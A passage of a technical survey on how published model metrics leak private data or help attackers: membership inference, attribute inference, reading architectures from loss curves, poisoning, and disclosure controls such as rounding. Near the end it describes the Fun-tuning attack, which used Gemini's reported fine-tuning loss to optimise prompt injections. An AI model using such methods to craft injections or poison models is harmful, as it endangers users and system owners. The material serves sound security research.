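| Texas income, race | 69.0% | 71.5% | 76.4% |

Correcting the first guess on Adult raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 85.1%. Most of the success therefore comes from the baseline guess, which would be just as accurate if the lender had published nothing. The correction adds about four points, or roughly 650 more correct guesses among the 15,000 people in the training data. This gain comes from the fairness constraint, because the stronger attacker already had all the other information the correction uses.

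The gain also depends on the metric. For the first guess on Adult, it was 4.3 points with statistical parity and 0.2 with equal opportunity, which doesn't cover people with a negative label. The attacker gained less when the fairness standard was looser.

Keeping the fairness level secret does little to stop the attack. When Ferry and colleagues had the attacker estimate the level from the second dataset, the attack's accuracy on Adult with statistical parity was 85.6%, compared with 85.8% when the attacker knew it. The leak comes mainly from the model being fair, not from the published figure. They also argue that differential privacy can't stop the correction, because the correction relies on a pattern across the whole dataset. The noise needed to hide one person among 15,000 would barely change a group average.

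### Later work on privacy in audits

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) found that standard attacks were worse at inferring protected attributes from fair models than from biased ones. However, an attacker who could compare a biased model with its fairer replacement did better than the standard attacks, so developers who keep both versions available create a risk that neither version poses alone.

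Some systems let organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and in some of these, each organisation sends a central server a fairness metric along with its model. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* that this metric can also help an attacker infer who was in the training data. They proposed encrypting the metric so that the server can use it without reading it, but this would not protect a figure that an auditor has to publish.

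Other recent work tries to change the audit. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes replacing the usual series of queries with a non-iterative procedure meant to protect users' privacy, which would remove the repeated answers that Attribute-Reveal needs. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) considers an adversary who knows about the fairness test, but the paper addresses the security of the audit and the model, not of the protected attributes.

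According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it or the records are inconsistent. Many audits can therefore leak less than these attacks assume, since an attacker can recover only what the compliance team has on file. To make audits more reliable, the paper proposes a standard with nine fields to complete in every report, but each additional figure about a small group would give an attacker more information.

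## Inferring facts about training records from error rates

An average over a whole dataset rarely singles out one person in the training data. The attacks in this section therefore combine a reported metric with the model's predictions for individual people, which the attacker gets by querying the model. The metric helps the attacker interpret those predictions, but its contribution ranges from essential to almost nothing, depending on the attack.

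### Membership inference and the generalization gap

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Wu and Cao trace the idea to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics about a DNA database could reveal whether it contained a specific genome.

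Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a random record from the training data (a member) or one from the population the training data came from (a non-member). The attacker sees the whole record, including its true label, queries the model and guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

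advantage = share of members called members − share of non-members called members

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and perfect guessing an advantage of 1.

The simplest attack is to guess "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data. Hence

advantage = training accuracy − accuracy on new data

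which is the generalization gap. Suppose a model has a training accuracy of 0.95 and a test accuracy of 0.80. The attack recognizes 95% of members but also calls 80% of non-members members, so its advantage is 0.15. Its balanced accuracy is (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

The attacker can make these guesses without knowing either accuracy, but can use the two figures to calculate how far to trust each guess. If members and non-members are equally likely, a correct prediction raises the probability of membership from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. A wrong prediction lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%, so the model's mistakes are more informative than its correct predictions. If only 1% of the people the attacker is considering were in the training data, a correct prediction raises the probability to just 1.2%.

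Many developers publish only the test accuracy. A test accuracy of 0.80 still limits the gap between training and test accuracy to 0.20, because training accuracy cannot exceed 1. An attacker who knows the training algorithm and has similar data can also train copies of the model and measure the gap in those copies.

### Using the published average loss

Whether a prediction is right or wrong is a crude signal of whether a record was in the training data. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate the record's log-loss. Yeom and colleagues compare this with the average training loss, which developers often report for new neural networks, and guess that the model was trained on the record if its loss is no higher than the average.

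Suppose the published average loss is 0.10. The attacker uses this figure as the threshold, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.10), or 0.905, for the true label. A record whose true label gets a probability of 0.97 has a loss of 0.03, so the attacker calls it a member. A record with a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.22, so the attacker calls it a non-member. The simpler attack would call both members if the model classified both correctly.

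Yeom and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers and compared it with an earlier one by Shokri and colleagues, which trains hundreds of "shadow models" to imitate the target. Half the records were members, so calling everything a member would have a precision of 0.5. Both attacks found more than 99% of the members:

| Images | Precision, average-loss attack | Precision, shadow models |
|---|---|---|
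| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.874 | over 0.99 |

These precisions correspond to advantages of roughly 0.02, 0.55 and 0.85 for the average-loss attack. With one query per record and one published number, this attack achieved most of what the shadow-model attack did on CIFAR-10, though neither achieved much on MNIST. The CIFAR models had only 7,500 training images each, which encourages overfitting (performing much better on the training data than on new data), so the attack would probably do worse against models trained on the full datasets.

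The same idea works for models that predict a number, such as a dose. Developers often publish a standard error, the typical size of the model's errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the attacker knows the standard error on both training data and new data, the best threshold is the error size at which membership and non-membership are equally likely. When the standard error on new data is twice that on training data, the threshold is 1.36 times the training standard error, and the advantage is 0.32.

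An attacker who knows only the training standard error can use it as the threshold, which lowers the advantage to 0.30. In experiments by Yeom and colleagues, this threshold sometimes did better than the supposedly optimal one because the real training errors were more concentrated near zero than they would be in a normal distribution.

### A small gap does not show that a model is private

The gap equals the advantage of one simple attack, so it is a lower limit on the best attacker's advantage. A model could classify every record correctly but give the true label a probability of 0.99 for training records and 0.90 for new ones. Its gap would be zero, yet the average-loss attack would identify every member, because members would have a loss of 0.010 and non-members 0.105.

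Stronger attacks also account for some records being easier to predict than others. Wu and Cao describe attacks that compare the target with a reference model that the attacker trains on other data. Suppose the target gives an unusual record's true label a probability of 0.55 and the reference model gives it 0.05. The target's loss on the record is 0.60, well above an average of 0.10, so the average-loss attack would classify the record as a non-member. But the target gives the true label 11 times the probability the reference model does, which suggests that the target was trained on this record.

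According to Wu and Cao, attacks that use a reference model get good results more easily than attacks that use only the target. They also require more preparation, since the attacker needs data that resemble the training data but largely don't overlap with them. One recent attack on language models avoids this requirement by having the target generate the reference data. None of these comparisons needs a published average, so withholding the training loss would not stop them. Comparison is particularly important for language models. A good language model also predicts unseen text well, so a simple loss threshold produces many false positives.

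Yeom and colleagues also show that a dishonest supplier of training software could build in a leak that barely shows in accuracy figures. For each training record, the software uses secret keys to generate a few random-looking inputs with random-looking labels, and trains the model on these too. Someone with the keys can regenerate the inputs for any record and check whether the model returns the expected labels. With three extra inputs per record and ten classes, a record that was not used in training would pass this check by chance about one time in a thousand.

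On MNIST, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 for all but the smallest networks, although the gap never exceeded 0.05. The manipulation reduced accuracy by only 0.014. The CIFAR results are less useful as evidence here because those models had gaps of up to 0.52 and 0.82 and would have leaked information anyway.

Differential privacy puts an upper limit on a membership attack's advantage, which the gap cannot do. If the training procedure is differentially private with parameter ε, no membership attack of this kind can have an advantage above e^ε − 1, which is 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Once ε exceeds 0.69, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out, though a particular attack may still fail.

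### Model inversion for a hidden attribute

In the model inversion attacks discussed here, the attacker knows a person's true label and every attribute in their record except one. The attacker queries the model once for each possible value of the missing attribute to find which value best fits the true label.

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced this attack in 2014 for a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, partly from their genes. The attacker knows the patient's actual dose and wants to learn a genetic variant. For each variant, the attacker calculates how far the model's prediction would be from the actual dose. The attacker then uses the published standard error to estimate how likely an error of that size is, and multiplies this likelihood by how common the variant is.

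Suppose a patient takes 30 mg a week, and the model predicts 28 mg for variant A and 36 mg for variant B. One patient in five has variant A. If the published standard error is 4 mg, variant B is still more likely, at 60%, because it is much more common. If the standard error is 2 mg, an error of 6 mg is very unlikely, and variant A has a probability of 93%. The attacker's guess therefore depends on the published standard error. If both variants were equally common, the attacker would pick variant A in either case, because its prediction has the smaller error.

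### How the confusion matrix supplies the likelihood

A classifier has no standard error, so in 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues used the confusion matrix instead. Each row of the matrix shows how often the model gives each prediction to cases with a particular true label. For each possible value of the attribute, the attacker calculates

score = P(the model's prediction for that value, given the true label) × P(that value)

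and chooses the value with the highest score. Dividing each score by their total gives a probability.

Take the 200-patient table, where recall is 0.85, and a patient who has the disease. The hidden attribute is 1 for 30% of people and 0 for the rest. When the attacker enters the patient's other details, the model predicts "positive" if the attribute is 1 and "negative" if it is 0:

| Attribute | Model's prediction | How often ill patients get this prediction | Share of people with this value | Score |
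|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| 1 | Positive | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.255 |

The probability that the attribute is 1 is 0.255 / 0.360, or 71%, up from 30% before the attack. If recall had been below 0.70, the attacker would have guessed 0, because the model would have made too many mistakes for its predictions to outweigh the attribute's rarity. The attacker can't make this judgement from the two predictions alone.

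If the model makes the same prediction for both values of the hidden attribute, the matrix contributes the same factor to each score and the probability stays at 30%. The attacker therefore learns nothing new about a person unless the attribute changes the prediction.

The 71% figure also assumes that recall is the same for ill patients with and without the attribute, and it uses the attribute's frequency among all people, which may differ from its frequency among ill patients. The original attack uses a confusion matrix calculated on the training data, but most published matrices come from test data. If the model is overfitted, these matrices understate its accuracy on the training data.

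### A comparison with attacks that use no confusion matrix

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), compared the 2015 attack with two of their own. Their confidence-based attack needs neither the confusion matrix nor the frequency of the attribute:

- If the model predicts the true label for only one value of the attribute, choose that value.
- If it predicts the true label for several values, choose the one for which it is most confident.
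- If it is wrong for every value, choose the one for which it is least confident.

The label-only attack by Mehnaz and colleagues uses the model's predicted labels but not its confidence scores. The attacker collects the people for whom only one value of the unknown attribute makes the model predict the correct label, assumes that this value is right, and trains a second model on these examples to predict the attribute for everyone. Mehnaz and colleagues say that the attack indirectly assumes knowledge of the confusion matrix, because the attacker has to know the true labels of the whole training set.

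The attacks were tested on decision trees trained on two large datasets. The General Social Survey model was trained on 15,235 people and predicts how happy someone's marriage is. The hidden attribute is whether the person watched an X-rated film in the past year, which 19.8% had done. The other dataset is the Adult census data on income, with 35,222 people. Its hidden attribute is whether the person is married, and 48% were.

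Accuracy is a poor measure of success when an attribute is rare, as Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020), in *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*, had already argued. Always answering "no" in the General Social Survey is right for 80.2% of people and finds nobody who watched such a film. The table therefore includes the G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, which random guessing cannot raise above 50%:

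| Dataset and attack | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, always "no" | 80.2% | None | 0% | 0% |
| General Social Survey, confusion matrix | 77.7% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| General Social Survey, confidence-based | 61.3% | 25.4% | 49.4% | 56.3% |
| General Social Survey, label-only | 48.2% | 21.1% | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| Adult, always "single" | 52.0% | None | 0% | 0% |
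| Adult, confusion matrix | 61.3% | 88.1% | 22.4% | 46.7% |
| Adult, confidence-based | 70.3% | 86.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% |
| Adult, label-only | 70.1% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 64.7% |

When the confusion-matrix attack predicted that someone in the General Social Survey had watched an X-rated film, it was right 20.5% of the time, hardly better than picking people at random. The other two attacks weren't much more precise, but they made that prediction far more often.

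The matrix can lead the attacker to choose the value for which the model's prediction is wrong. The tree classifies 83.7% of people in "pretty happy" marriages as "very happy" and the other 16.3% correctly. Suppose that, for one of these people, the tree makes this mistake only if the hidden attribute is "yes". The score for "yes" is 0.837 × 0.198 = 0.166, and the score for "no", which gives the correct label, is 0.163 × 0.802 = 0.131. An attacker using this formula would therefore choose "yes", while the confidence-based attack would give "no".

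On Adult, the confusion matrix made no difference to the guesses. Where the hidden attribute, marital status, changed the prediction, the matrix entries always favoured the value that gave the correct label. The confidence-based attack's first rule is to choose that same value. Both attacks classed 4,299 of these people as married and were right about 3,788 of them. The attacks differed only on the other 25,959 people, for whom marital status did not affect whether the prediction was correct. The confusion-matrix attack classed them all as single, the more common value, whereas the confidence-based attack correctly identified another 3,876 married people but added 733 mistakes.

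Mehnaz and colleagues also tested attacks on a decision tree trained on a survey of 331 people to predict how someone likes their steak. The attacks tried to infer which of four age groups each person belonged to. The confidence-based attack was right for 47.1% of people and the label-only attack for 40.2%. They report that the confusion-matrix attack chose ages 30 to 44 for everyone and was right for 28.1%. That last figure is probably too low, because for 75 people only one age group made the tree predict the correct label, and the tree was so accurate on its training data that the attack's formula should have picked that group almost every time.

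### Do these attacks only exploit correlations in the population?

Someone who knows that a person earns over $50,000 can guess that they are married without querying any model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) tests whether attacks do better than this kind of guessing. It compares them with imputation, which predicts a missing attribute from a person's other attributes without using the target model. On census and Texas hospital data, imputation beat three attacks that use only the model's outputs, including the confidence-based attack of Mehnaz and colleagues. A fourth attack did about as well as imputation. The paper concludes that these attacks do not appear to add significant privacy risk beyond imputation in the settings it tested.

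The counts that Mehnaz and colleagues publish for Adult support the objection. Of the 8,773 people in the training data who earned over $50,000, 7,565 were married, compared with 9,328 of the other 26,449. A rule that guesses "married" for everyone in the higher-income group and "single" for everyone else is therefore right for 70.1% of people. The confidence-based attack was right for 70.3%, using two queries per person. Against a neural network trained on the same data, the label-only attack produced the same counts as this rule, and the second model that the attack trained used only income.

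The label-only attack on that network was right for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men. Since its guesses match the income rule, this difference reflects how well income predicts marriage in each group. The paper presents it as a sign that some groups are more vulnerable, but it gives no evidence that the network remembered more about women.

Yeom and colleagues deal with the problem by changing the measure. They subtract the attack's success rate on people outside the training data from its success rate on people in it, so a pattern that holds for everyone cancels out. For the 2014 attack with two equally common values and normally distributed errors, this advantage depends on the standard errors and on how much the hidden attribute changes the prediction. Suppose that errors on new data are twice as large as on training data:

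| Change in the prediction, in training standard errors | Success on training records | Success on other people | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 0.15 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.006 |

In the last row, the attacker learns nearly everyone's attribute, but being in the training data barely changes a person's risk. If the standard errors are equal, the advantage is zero however often the attack succeeds.

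By this measure, some models leak facts about their training records. Yeom and colleagues trained models on three-quarters of a dataset of 4,819 warfarin patients and attacked them to infer two genetic attributes. The advantage was sizeable and grew with overfitting. They did better than the 2014 attack by trying each genetic variant and using a membership attack to test whether the completed record was in the training data. Neither approach could effectively infer whether someone had rated a particular film in a Netflix dataset.

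The steak survey may be another case of memorization. For 75 people, only one age group made the model give the correct label, and that was the person's real age group in 72 cases. Age is unlikely to predict taste in steak so well in the general population, and the decision tree was 96% accurate on data from which a neural network learned almost nothing. The survey had so few people that Mehnaz and colleagues used all of them for training, so they could not check whether the attack failed on people outside the training data.

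For the two larger datasets, Mehnaz and colleagues also tested the attacks on people whose records the models had never seen. The attacks worked equally well on these people, so by Yeom and colleagues' measure they had almost no advantage. Mehnaz and colleagues conclude, more worryingly, that releasing a model can expose people who never contributed data to it. They assume the attacker has no similar dataset and so cannot do imputation. For this attacker, the model may be the source of the correlation.

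*Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* (2021) gives some support to this reply. In its attack, the attacker first infers from the model how strongly the hidden attribute correlates with the others, then generates synthetic datasets with those correlations and uses them to estimate the attribute. On a dataset of football players, this significantly outperformed the attacks of Fredrikson and colleagues. An attacker can thus learn patterns from a model that imputation would otherwise need separate data to find. Differential privacy offers little protection against this attack or others that rely on patterns across a whole dataset.

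## Learning about the model and planning attacks on it

Performance figures can also reveal a model's design, such as its architecture and the settings its developers chose for training. Developers may want to keep the design secret because finding good settings takes many expensive trials, and because an outsider who knows the design can plan other attacks more easily.

### Reading a model's design from its loss curve

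Developers often plot a model's average loss during training, on both training data and test data, to show how quickly it learns and whether it overfits. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, showed that the shape of these curves can give away the design of an image classifier. Their attacker is a passive reader who has a screenshot of the plot and never queries the model. The attacker does need data similar to the training data, and a list of possible designs that includes the right one. The attack has four steps:

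1. Train many shadow models on the similar data, with settings picked at random from the list.
2. Draw the loss curves of each shadow model in the same style as the published plot.
3. Train an image classifier to recognise the settings from a picture of the curves.
4. Run this classifier on the published plot.

Zhang and colleagues trained 2,250 shadow models and 750 target models on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). The models varied in architecture, in optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training) and in batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment). The table shows how often the attack identified each setting from a plot with labelled axes:

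| Setting | Guessing | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (six options) | 17% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Batch size (four options) | 25% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 86.9% |
| Optimizer (two options) | 50% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 84.0% |

Without axes, the attack identified the architecture less often (78.4%, 76.2% and 56.7%), but its results for batch size fell by less than one point. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of 95.3% for architecture on CIFAR-10, which probably applies when the attacker already knows the optimizer and batch size, as the figure quoted beside it does.

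The attack relied mostly on the first ten points of the curves, which cover two passes through the training data. This may explain why batch size is so easy to recognise. With 20,000 training images, a model with a batch size of 64 adjusts its parameters about 313 times in the first pass, and a model with a batch size of 512 about 39 times, so their losses soon differ. An attacker would learn much less from a final accuracy figure, because models with different settings ended up about equally accurate.

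### The same attack on t-SNE plots

Zhang and colleagues also attacked t-SNE plots, which are not performance metrics. A t-SNE plot maps individual test cases and puts two cases close together if the model represents them similarly internally. The attack on these plots identified the architecture 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the dataset, and the optimizer 73% to 97% of the time. It identified the batch size 53% to 61% of the time, much less often than the attack on loss curves did.

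The results depend on how well the attacker can imitate the target. When the shadow models were trained on CIFAR-10 and the target on SVHN, the attack on t-SNE plots identified only 22.9% of architectures, not much better than guessing. Further training on 5% as many SVHN shadow models raised this to 60.3%. A mismatch in one setting of the plotting program could also reduce the attack's accuracy to that of guessing. Zhang and colleagues report these tests only for t-SNE plots, but attacks on loss curves may be just as sensitive, since the loss depends heavily on the dataset.

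### Smoothing the curve

To protect loss curves, Zhang and colleagues tried adding random noise and two kinds of smoothing. The lighter kind, from the popular tool TensorBoard, mixes a little of the previous value into each point. The stronger kind averages each point with the ones that follow it. They then tested an adaptive attacker, who knows about the smoothing and trains on smoothed curves as well as original ones. These are the results for architecture on SVHN:

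| Published curve | Original attack, with axes | Adaptive attack, with axes | Original attack, no axes | Adaptive attack, no axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.8% | 89.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Lighter smoothing | 81.1% | 89.6% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Stronger smoothing | 44.5% | 84.1% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| Random noise | 48.5% | Not reported | 48.4% | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their defences fail against an adaptive attacker, which holds for plots with axes, where stronger smoothing lowers the attacker's accuracy by only about five points. Without axes, the same smoothing lowers it by 18 points, which the attacker doesn't recover. Even then, the attack is right more than three times as often as guessing, and a loss curve without axes is not much use to readers. Random noise distorted the curves most. In one example, it pushed the training loss well above the test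 loss where the original curve showed no such gap.

The defences for t-SNE plots worked no better. The most effective one set the smallest 40% of the model's internal values to zero before drawing the plot, which cut the attack's accuracy from 74.1% to 33.9%. But an attacker who adapted to this defence reached 83.4%, higher than with no defence.

### What the design is worth to an attacker

Many research papers state the architecture, so the attack matters mainly when developers publish a plot but withhold the settings behind it. An attacker who recovers those settings could use them for evasion, which means altering an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. A common approach is to alter the input until it fools the attacker's own model, then try it on the target. Suya and colleagues explain that success depends on how similar the two models are.

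Zhang and colleagues tested this with settings inferred from t-SNE plots. With the weakest alterations, the target misclassified 54.1% of images prepared on a shadow model with the inferred settings, 50.6% of those prepared on a randomly chosen shadow model, and 61.6% of those prepared with full access to the target. Using the inferred settings instead of a random model therefore gave about a third of the gain that full access gave, and the same was true for stronger alterations. However, the results had standard deviations of 6 to 9 points, so a gain of three or four points is weak evidence that the plots help.

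Knowing the architecture might matter more for poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) found that all but one of the methods it tested did far worse when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the victim's model and prepared the poisoned data on a different architecture. Attackers may also lack other information. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), an attacker who lacked both the training data and the model's prior (its initial assumptions about the parameters) did much worse unless the alterations to the input were small.

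### Choosing a target from the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix could help an attacker decide what to attack. If a classifier often mistakes one class for another, some cases of the first class probably lie close to the boundary between the two, where a small alteration may be enough to change the prediction. In the 200-patient example, the classifier misses 15% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, so an attacker who would accept either kind of error might start with the ill patients. With many classes, an attacker could also use the matrix to guess which wrong answer would be easiest to produce. An attacker who poisons the training data might likewise concentrate on two classes that the model already separates poorly.

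A confusion matrix doesn't show which cases are close to the decision boundary or what change would move them across it. Some confusion also comes from ambiguous or mislabelled cases, from which the attacker learns nothing about the other cases. Mehnaz and colleagues list the confusion matrix among the things an attacker may know, but for model inversion, not evasion or poisoning.

A model's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to how easy it is to fool. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and colleagues, 2018) tested five classifiers on images with computer-generated noise patterns added. The least accurate classifier got 29.4% of the original images wrong, and for 98.3% of images, at least one of 1,000 patterns fooled it. A classifier that got 20.1% of the original images wrong could be fooled on 87.0% of images.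 Another version of that classifier, which its developers had trained to resist altered images, had the same error rate on the original images but could be fooled on 79.4%.

### Accuracy as a sign that an attack is working

An attacker who slips altered records into a hospital's training data may have no access to the finished model. If the hospital then reports that accuracy has fallen from 0.885 to 0.840, the attacker learns that the altered records probably did some damage.

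How much a reported performance figure helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes availability attacks, which make a model worse overall, from integrity attacks, which cause errors on chosen cases. It judges an availability attack by the model's loss on clean data, which is close to what a published test score measures. An integrity attacker cares only about the chosen cases, which may barely affect the average.

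Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes. An attack that lowers recall for one class from 0.90 to 0.60 lowers accuracy by 0.03, and a confusion matrix would show which class was affected. An attack on a single image changes accuracy by at most 0.0001, and only if that image is in the test set.

A model's accuracy can reveal little about whether it has been poisoned. *MetaPoison* (2020), which describes a method for targeted poisoning, reports results for 72 models trained on CIFAR-10 at each of three levels of poisoning. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% at all three levels, and the curves were indistinguishable. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), which deals with models that many participants train together, describes an attack that makes a model classify green cars as birds but leaves it accurate on everything else. Such attacks are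 hard for developers to notice, but for the same reason an attacker can't tell from a published accuracy figure whether they worked.

The attacker also has to wait for the developers to retrain the model and report a new score, and the developers may have changed other things in the meantime.

### One score compared with individual answers

If a model is tested on 200 cases, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible lists of which ones it got right, but only 201 possible accuracy figures. The list can therefore hold 200 bits of information and the accuracy figure at most 7.7. Anyone with the list can calculate the accuracy, but not the other way round.

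This matters most if the attacker alters each input differently. If three of ten altered inputs fool the model, the attacker can tell which three from individual answers but not from a total. Confidence scores are more useful than either, because they also show whether a failed alteration brought the model closer to a mistake. When Co and colleagues attacked images one at a time, they let the attacker see the model's probabilities because right-or-wrong answers gave the search too little information. The attack then fooled the model on 91.6% of the images the model had originally classified correctly, with an average of seven queries per success.

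A total is much more useful to an attacker who applies the same alteration to every input, because the attacker's goal is then to raise the share of errors. The boosting attack on leaderboards shows that rough scores for a whole dataset can guide a search. An attacker can also use an error rate to estimate how far a record is from the model's decision boundary. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) does this with the error rate on noisy records, though its attacker has to query the model to measure that rate.

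### The closest published attacks

There is little evidence that anyone could carry out evasion or poisoning with reported metrics alone. Existing classifications of attackers mostly cover other kinds of knowledge. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attackers by what they know about the architecture, parameters and training data. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, lists poisoning attacks that use "decision-based" or "score-based" feedback, but these terms normally refer to a model's outputs on single inputs.

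The nearest case for evasion is another experiment by Co and colleagues, who looked for one noise pattern that would fool an image classifier when added to almost any image. Only four numbers determined each pattern, which kept the search small. A program added a pattern to a set of 50 to 500 images, measured the classifier's error rate, and used the results so far to choose the next pattern. It found its best pattern within 100 measurements. With a set of 50 images, that pattern caused errors on 78.0% of them and on 71.4% of 5,000 other images. The classifier got 22.3% wrong without any pattern.

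The error rates were useful mainly for comparing patterns. A typical random pattern caused errors on 57.7% of images, but about one in fifty random patterns caused errors on more than 70%. Someone who tried 100 random patterns and kept the best would probably have done about as well as the program, if they had enough images to compare the patterns reliably. They would still have needed the error rates to know which pattern to keep.

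This attacker had more access than a reader of published figures. The program sent every altered image to the classifier and calculated the error rate from the answers, which takes 5,000 queries for 50 images and 100 patterns. The search itself used only the 100 error rates, so it could also have worked with a service that ran its model on an outsider's images and returned only the error rate. A published accuracy figure would not have been enough, because the attacker has no control over the inputs behind it. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) also describes a search for one alteration that works on a whole set of images, and that search also relies on the model's label for each image.

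Google let customers fine-tune its Gemini language models, that is, train them further on the customers' own data, and returned the training loss so that customers could follow progress. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or other text that a language model will process. They submitted many variants of an injection, each with the response they wanted, and used the losses to estimate which variants brought the model closer to that response.

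To find out how much the loss contributed, they repeated the attack with random numbers in its place. The table shows the average success rate on 40 test injections:

| Version of the injection | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Variants chosen with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Variants chosen with the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Guiding the search with the loss instead of random numbers raised the success rate by about 21 points on each model. The random version also beat the original because Labunets and colleagues tested variants on the model during the search and kept the most successful one. This testing requires query access. Variants developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro also worked on a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeding 86.5% of the time if the loss had guided the search and 82.5% if random numbers had, a difference small enough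 to be chance.

Each loss in this attack also described a single example rather than a whole dataset. In April 2025, Google restricted the training settings and made each reported loss cover at least four examples, so that customers could no longer match a loss to one input. Labunets and colleagues point out that such restrictions can also hurt ordinary customers, who rely on the same settings and losses to train their models well.

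## Limiting leakage from figures that are published once

Someone who publishes performance figures in a paper, instructions for use or a model card (a short standard description of a model) can decide beforehand how much to include. They have to guard only against passive readers, who might rebuild the confusion matrix, read labels off an ROC curve, compare two reports, or use the figures to interpret the model's answers about individuals.

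Many figures need no protection. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) advises checkers to first assume that a figure identifies nobody, then look for a specific chain of events that could lead to a breach and judge how plausible it is. For the 200 patients, the chain could start with an employee who has the list of flagged patients. There is usually no such chain for a model tested on public photographs, so hiding digits would only make the results less useful.

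### Rounding and ranges

Rounding can keep readers from rebuilding the confusion matrix, but two decimals are too many for the 200 patients, because a reader who knows that 60 are ill and 140 are healthy can recover the exact table. If the hospital rounds to the nearest 0.05, it prints an accuracy of 0.90, a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. The recall is consistent with 50, 51 or 52 true positives, and the specificity with 123 to 129 true negatives. Of these 21 combinations, 18 are also consistent with the accuracy.

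Readers lose little information when recall is rounded to the nearest 0.05, because rounding changes the figure by at most 0.025. The sampling uncertainty is often much larger. With only 60 ill patients, the 95% confidence interval for a recall of 0.85 runs from about 0.74 to 0.92.

A range such as "recall between 0.80 and 0.90" works in the same way, provided the publisher fixes its limits without looking at the result. A confidence interval doesn't give this protection, because its limits depend on the counts. Baygin and colleagues give an interval of 0.348 to 0.933 for an accuracy of 0.700 with ten participants. With 20 participants, the same accuracy would have an interval of 0.457 to 0.881. A reader can work out from the first interval alone that the model classified seven of ten people correctly, so a publisher who rounds the accuracy needs to round the interval too.

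### Merging and suppressing small cells

Facilities that give researchers access to confidential data often forbid the release of small counts. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets out the rules of one such facility for health research. No count under 10, including zero, may leave the facility, and neither may a percentage that refers to fewer than 10 people. The 9 false negatives in the example break this rule. A recall of 0.85 published with the total of 60 ill patients arguably breaks it too, since the remaining 15% are 9 people.

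A zero in a table can turn a probability into a certainty. If the table had shown no false negatives, anyone who knew that a patient was not flagged would know that the patient was healthy. Ritchie calls this class disclosure.

If the totals are visible, a reader can recover a single hidden cell by subtraction. For example, 60 ill patients minus 51 true positives leaves 9 false negatives. UK LLC therefore requires researchers to mask cells by row and by column, which means hiding all four counts in a table with two rows and two columns. This still fails if the hospital also publishes the accuracy, because a reader can then calculate the whole table from 140 healthy patients, 65 flagged patients and 177 correct predictions.

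The hospital could instead merge the 9 false negatives and 14 false positives into 23 errors. Readers would still know the accuracy, but not how many ill patients the model missed, which may be what they most need to know about a medical test. Merging hides less from readers when there are many classes, because the publisher can combine a few rare ones and keep the rest of the table.

### Smoothing an ROC curve

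A smoothed ROC curve has no steps, so nobody can read individual labels from it. Schalk, Rehms and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM*, use a common form of smoothing called the binormal curve. It treats the scores of ill and healthy patients as two normal distributions and describes the curve with two numbers:

- a is the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation for ill patients.
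- b is the standard deviation for healthy patients, divided by that for ill patients.

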